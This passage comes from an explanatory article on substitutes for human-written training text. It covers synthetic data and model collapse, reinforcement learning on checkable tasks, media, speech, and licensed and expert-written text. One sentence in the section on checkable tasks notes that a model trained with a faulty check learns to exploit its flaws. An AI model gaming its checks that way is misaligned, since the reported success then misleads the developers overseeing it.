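They also proved why this happens in a simple linear model. If new data replace old data, every generation adds the same amount of error, so the total after n generations is proportional to n. If new data are added to the old, generation i adds 1/i² as much error as the first, and the sum 1 + 1/4 + 1/9 + … stays below 1.65. If developers discard the human data but make each synthetic collection larger than the last, generation i adds 1/i as much, and the sum grows slowly but without limit. After 100 generations, the total error is 100 times the first generation's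 error with replacement, 5.2 times with larger synthetic collections and 1.63 times with accumulation.

The language experiment is less reassuring than the proof because GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 had written the original stories, so it is weak evidence about whether rare human knowledge survives. In a separate test on photographs of faces, the image models slowly got worse even with accumulated data, and lost details such as glasses.

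Synthetic data can also do harm even when the error is limited. *Recursive Learning Without Collapse* (2025) cites a result by Kazdan and colleagues that accumulating synthetic data produced a worse final model than training on real data alone. Kang and colleagues cite another study that found collapse in a small model when only 1% of its data was synthetic. In their own tests, which covered a single generation, rewritten text did no such damage, but textbook-style text raised the loss much as the theory of collapse predicts.

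*Position: Model Collapse Does Not Mean What You Think* (2025) counts eight definitions of model collapse and objects that many well-known studies unrealistically assume developers delete all earlier data. This is a strong objection to predictions of general collapse, since developers keep their old crawls. It is weaker for events and ideas that people write about from now on, because that writing reaches developers mixed with AI-written pages. Developers try to separate the two by cleaning data, watermarking model output and filtering it. *Language Generation with Replay* (Racca, Valko and Sanyal, 2026) shows mathematically that such methods can work in some settings and fail in others.

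### Tasks that a computer can check

In reinforcement learning, the new information comes from checking the model's output. A program runs code the model has written, or compares its answer with a known one, and the result can provide information that no text contains. Villalobos and colleagues cite AlphaZero, which learned board games by playing against itself, and AlphaGeometry, which learned entirely from synthetic attempts at geometry problems. In both cases, fixed rules determined what was correct.

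Mathematics and programming gained most from reinforcement learning because their answers are easy to check and developers chose to concentrate on them. o1 is much more capable than GPT-4o despite equal pre-training loss, which is good evidence that reinforcement learning can replace some new text, though the figures come from developers. Reinforcement learning may not explain all of the improvement, however. Epoch AI notes that heavier use of reinforcement learning, longer thinking and more computing per answer all arrived within the same few months.

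A pass or fail carries little information. If a model succeeds with probability p, the result is worth

−p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p) bits

A pass-or-fail result provides an average of one bit of information when the model succeeds half the time, 0.08 bits when it succeeds 1% of the time, and none when it always succeeds or always fails. By comparison, a loss of 0.9 nats per token is 1.3 bits per token of text, though much of that is unpredictable detail not worth learning. An attempt at a long task can run to many thousands of tokens and still provide no more than one bit on average.

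Good training tasks are scarce, even though a computer can generate unlimited easy arithmetic problems. A task has to be hard enough for the model to fail sometimes and easy enough for it to succeed sometimes, so new tasks are needed as models improve. Each task also needs a reliable check, because a model trained with a faulty one learns to exploit its flaws. As with compute, training on a fixed set of problems eventually stops producing gains.

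Developers are extending the method to other kinds of work. The K2-Horizon team trained separate versions of its largest model on search, office-type knowledge work, tool use, scientific reasoning, and following instructions while declining questions it can't answer. Each version worked in a setting such as a search engine or with a simulated user, and a verifier scored the outcome. In *OpenSeeker* (2026), an academic team built search questions from known facts, so the answers were known in advance. The team claims state-of-the-art results from only 11,700 synthetic examples. It trained its model to imitate worked solutions and did not use reinforcement learning, but the result suggests that a few thousand well-made tasks can be more useful than a much larger number of ordinary ones.

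Skills transfer between subjects in which computers can check the answers. For two of its smaller models, the K2-Horizon team got better results in programming when it started from a version already trained on mathematics. There is much weaker evidence that skills transfer to work that is hard to check. The team trained a separate version for each field, which suggests that it didn't expect practice in one to be enough for the others. METR's researchers also found none of the models' evaluation designs useful. When no program can check the work, researchers can have another model judge it, but then the training signal is only as good as that model's judgement.

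### Images, video and speech

Pictures and video contain information that people seldom write down, such as how objects move and fit together. Villalobos and colleagues estimate the stock of images at the equivalent of 300 trillion text tokens and video at 1,350 trillion. These estimates are rough and have no error ranges. Adding both to the indexed web's 510 trillion tokens would make the raw stock 4.2 times as large. That would delay the shortage by 1.6 years if training sets grow 2.4-fold a year, or by 3.6 years if they grow 1.5-fold.

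Both delays assume that a model learns as much from a token of video as from a token of text, which nobody has shown. Villalobos and colleagues cite experiments in which training on an even mix of text and other media improved results on both, but the benefit probably depends on the subject. A model may learn a lot about repairs from a video of a machine being repaired, and nothing about contract law. Scientific data has the same problem. A 2015 forecast put new genomic data at 2 million to 40 million terabytes a year by 2025, far more than all the text on the web, but most of it has little to do with the tasks people give language models.

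Speech is closer to writing, and software can transcribe it cheaply. At 150 words a minute, an hour of talk gives about 11,000 tokens. YouTube has said that people upload more than 500 hours of video every minute. A year of uploads at that rate would give only about 3 trillion tokens, even if someone were talking throughout. Recordings can add informal explanation and languages that are written less often, but they can't sustain the growth of training sets.

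### Private, licensed and commissioned text

Using private messages and text from closed platforms would delay the shortage by only about a year and a half. This text may also be poor training material, since Villalobos and colleagues expect social media posts to be of lower quality than web pages. Conversations with chatbots may be more useful because they show what people want and where the model went wrong. Shumailov and colleagues expect records of real human interaction to become more valuable as AI-written text spreads. But each company can collect these conversations only from its own users, who may object.

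Licensed text is often good but expensive. In 2024 the publisher HarperCollins offered authors a three-year AI licence worth $5,000 per book, split equally between author and publisher. If the books were as long as the average volume in the Harvard library set, a trillion tokens would cost about $20 billion at that price, about 40 times Epoch AI's estimate of the cost of training Grok 4. A developer could afford that price per book for selected books in subjects where its model is weak, but not for tens of trillions of tokens.

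Paying experts to write ordinary training text makes even less sense. Bloomberg reported in 2025 that OpenAI was paying former investment bankers $150 an hour to write prompts and build financial models. At that rate, a trillion tokens written at 40 words a minute would cost about $50 billion. But 11,700 tasks, the same number as OpenSeeker's examples, would cost under $18 million at ten hours each. Experts are affordable when they write tasks, worked solutions and marking schemes, particularly in fields such as law or finance where no program can check the answer. How far such training can go will depend on how many attempts a model can learn from before someone has to pay for another task.

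### The substitutes compared

Nvidia and the K2-Horizon team have released much of their data, so other researchers can repeat some of their tests. Until they do, the results for the largest models come from the developers' own reports (see table).

| Substitute | Evidence that it helps | Who reports it | Weakest point |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rewritten text | Up to ten times faster training in small models; trillions of tokens used in large ones | Researchers mostly at Meta for the small models; developers for the large ones | Adds few new facts, and its separate effect at the frontier is unknown |
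| Newly generated text | Gains in science questions and recall, but higher loss when textbooks dominate | Nvidia; Kang and colleagues | Errors and lost variety pass to the next model |
| Checkable tasks | Large gains in mathematics and programming | Epoch AI; developers for search and office work | Little evidence of transfer to work that is hard to check |
| Images and video | Some benefit when mixed with text | Experiments cited by Villalobos and colleagues | Unknown value per token |
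| Speech | Close to ordinary text, by assumption | No direct test here | Small volume |
| Private text | More than a quadrillion tokens exist | Villalobos and colleagues | Privacy, and ownership split between rivals |
| Licensed text | Books are among the best training text | Price from a publisher's offer | About $20 billion per trillion tokens at that price |
| Expert work | A small set of good examples can teach search | OpenSeeker's own team, using synthetic examples | No comparable test of expert-written tasks here |
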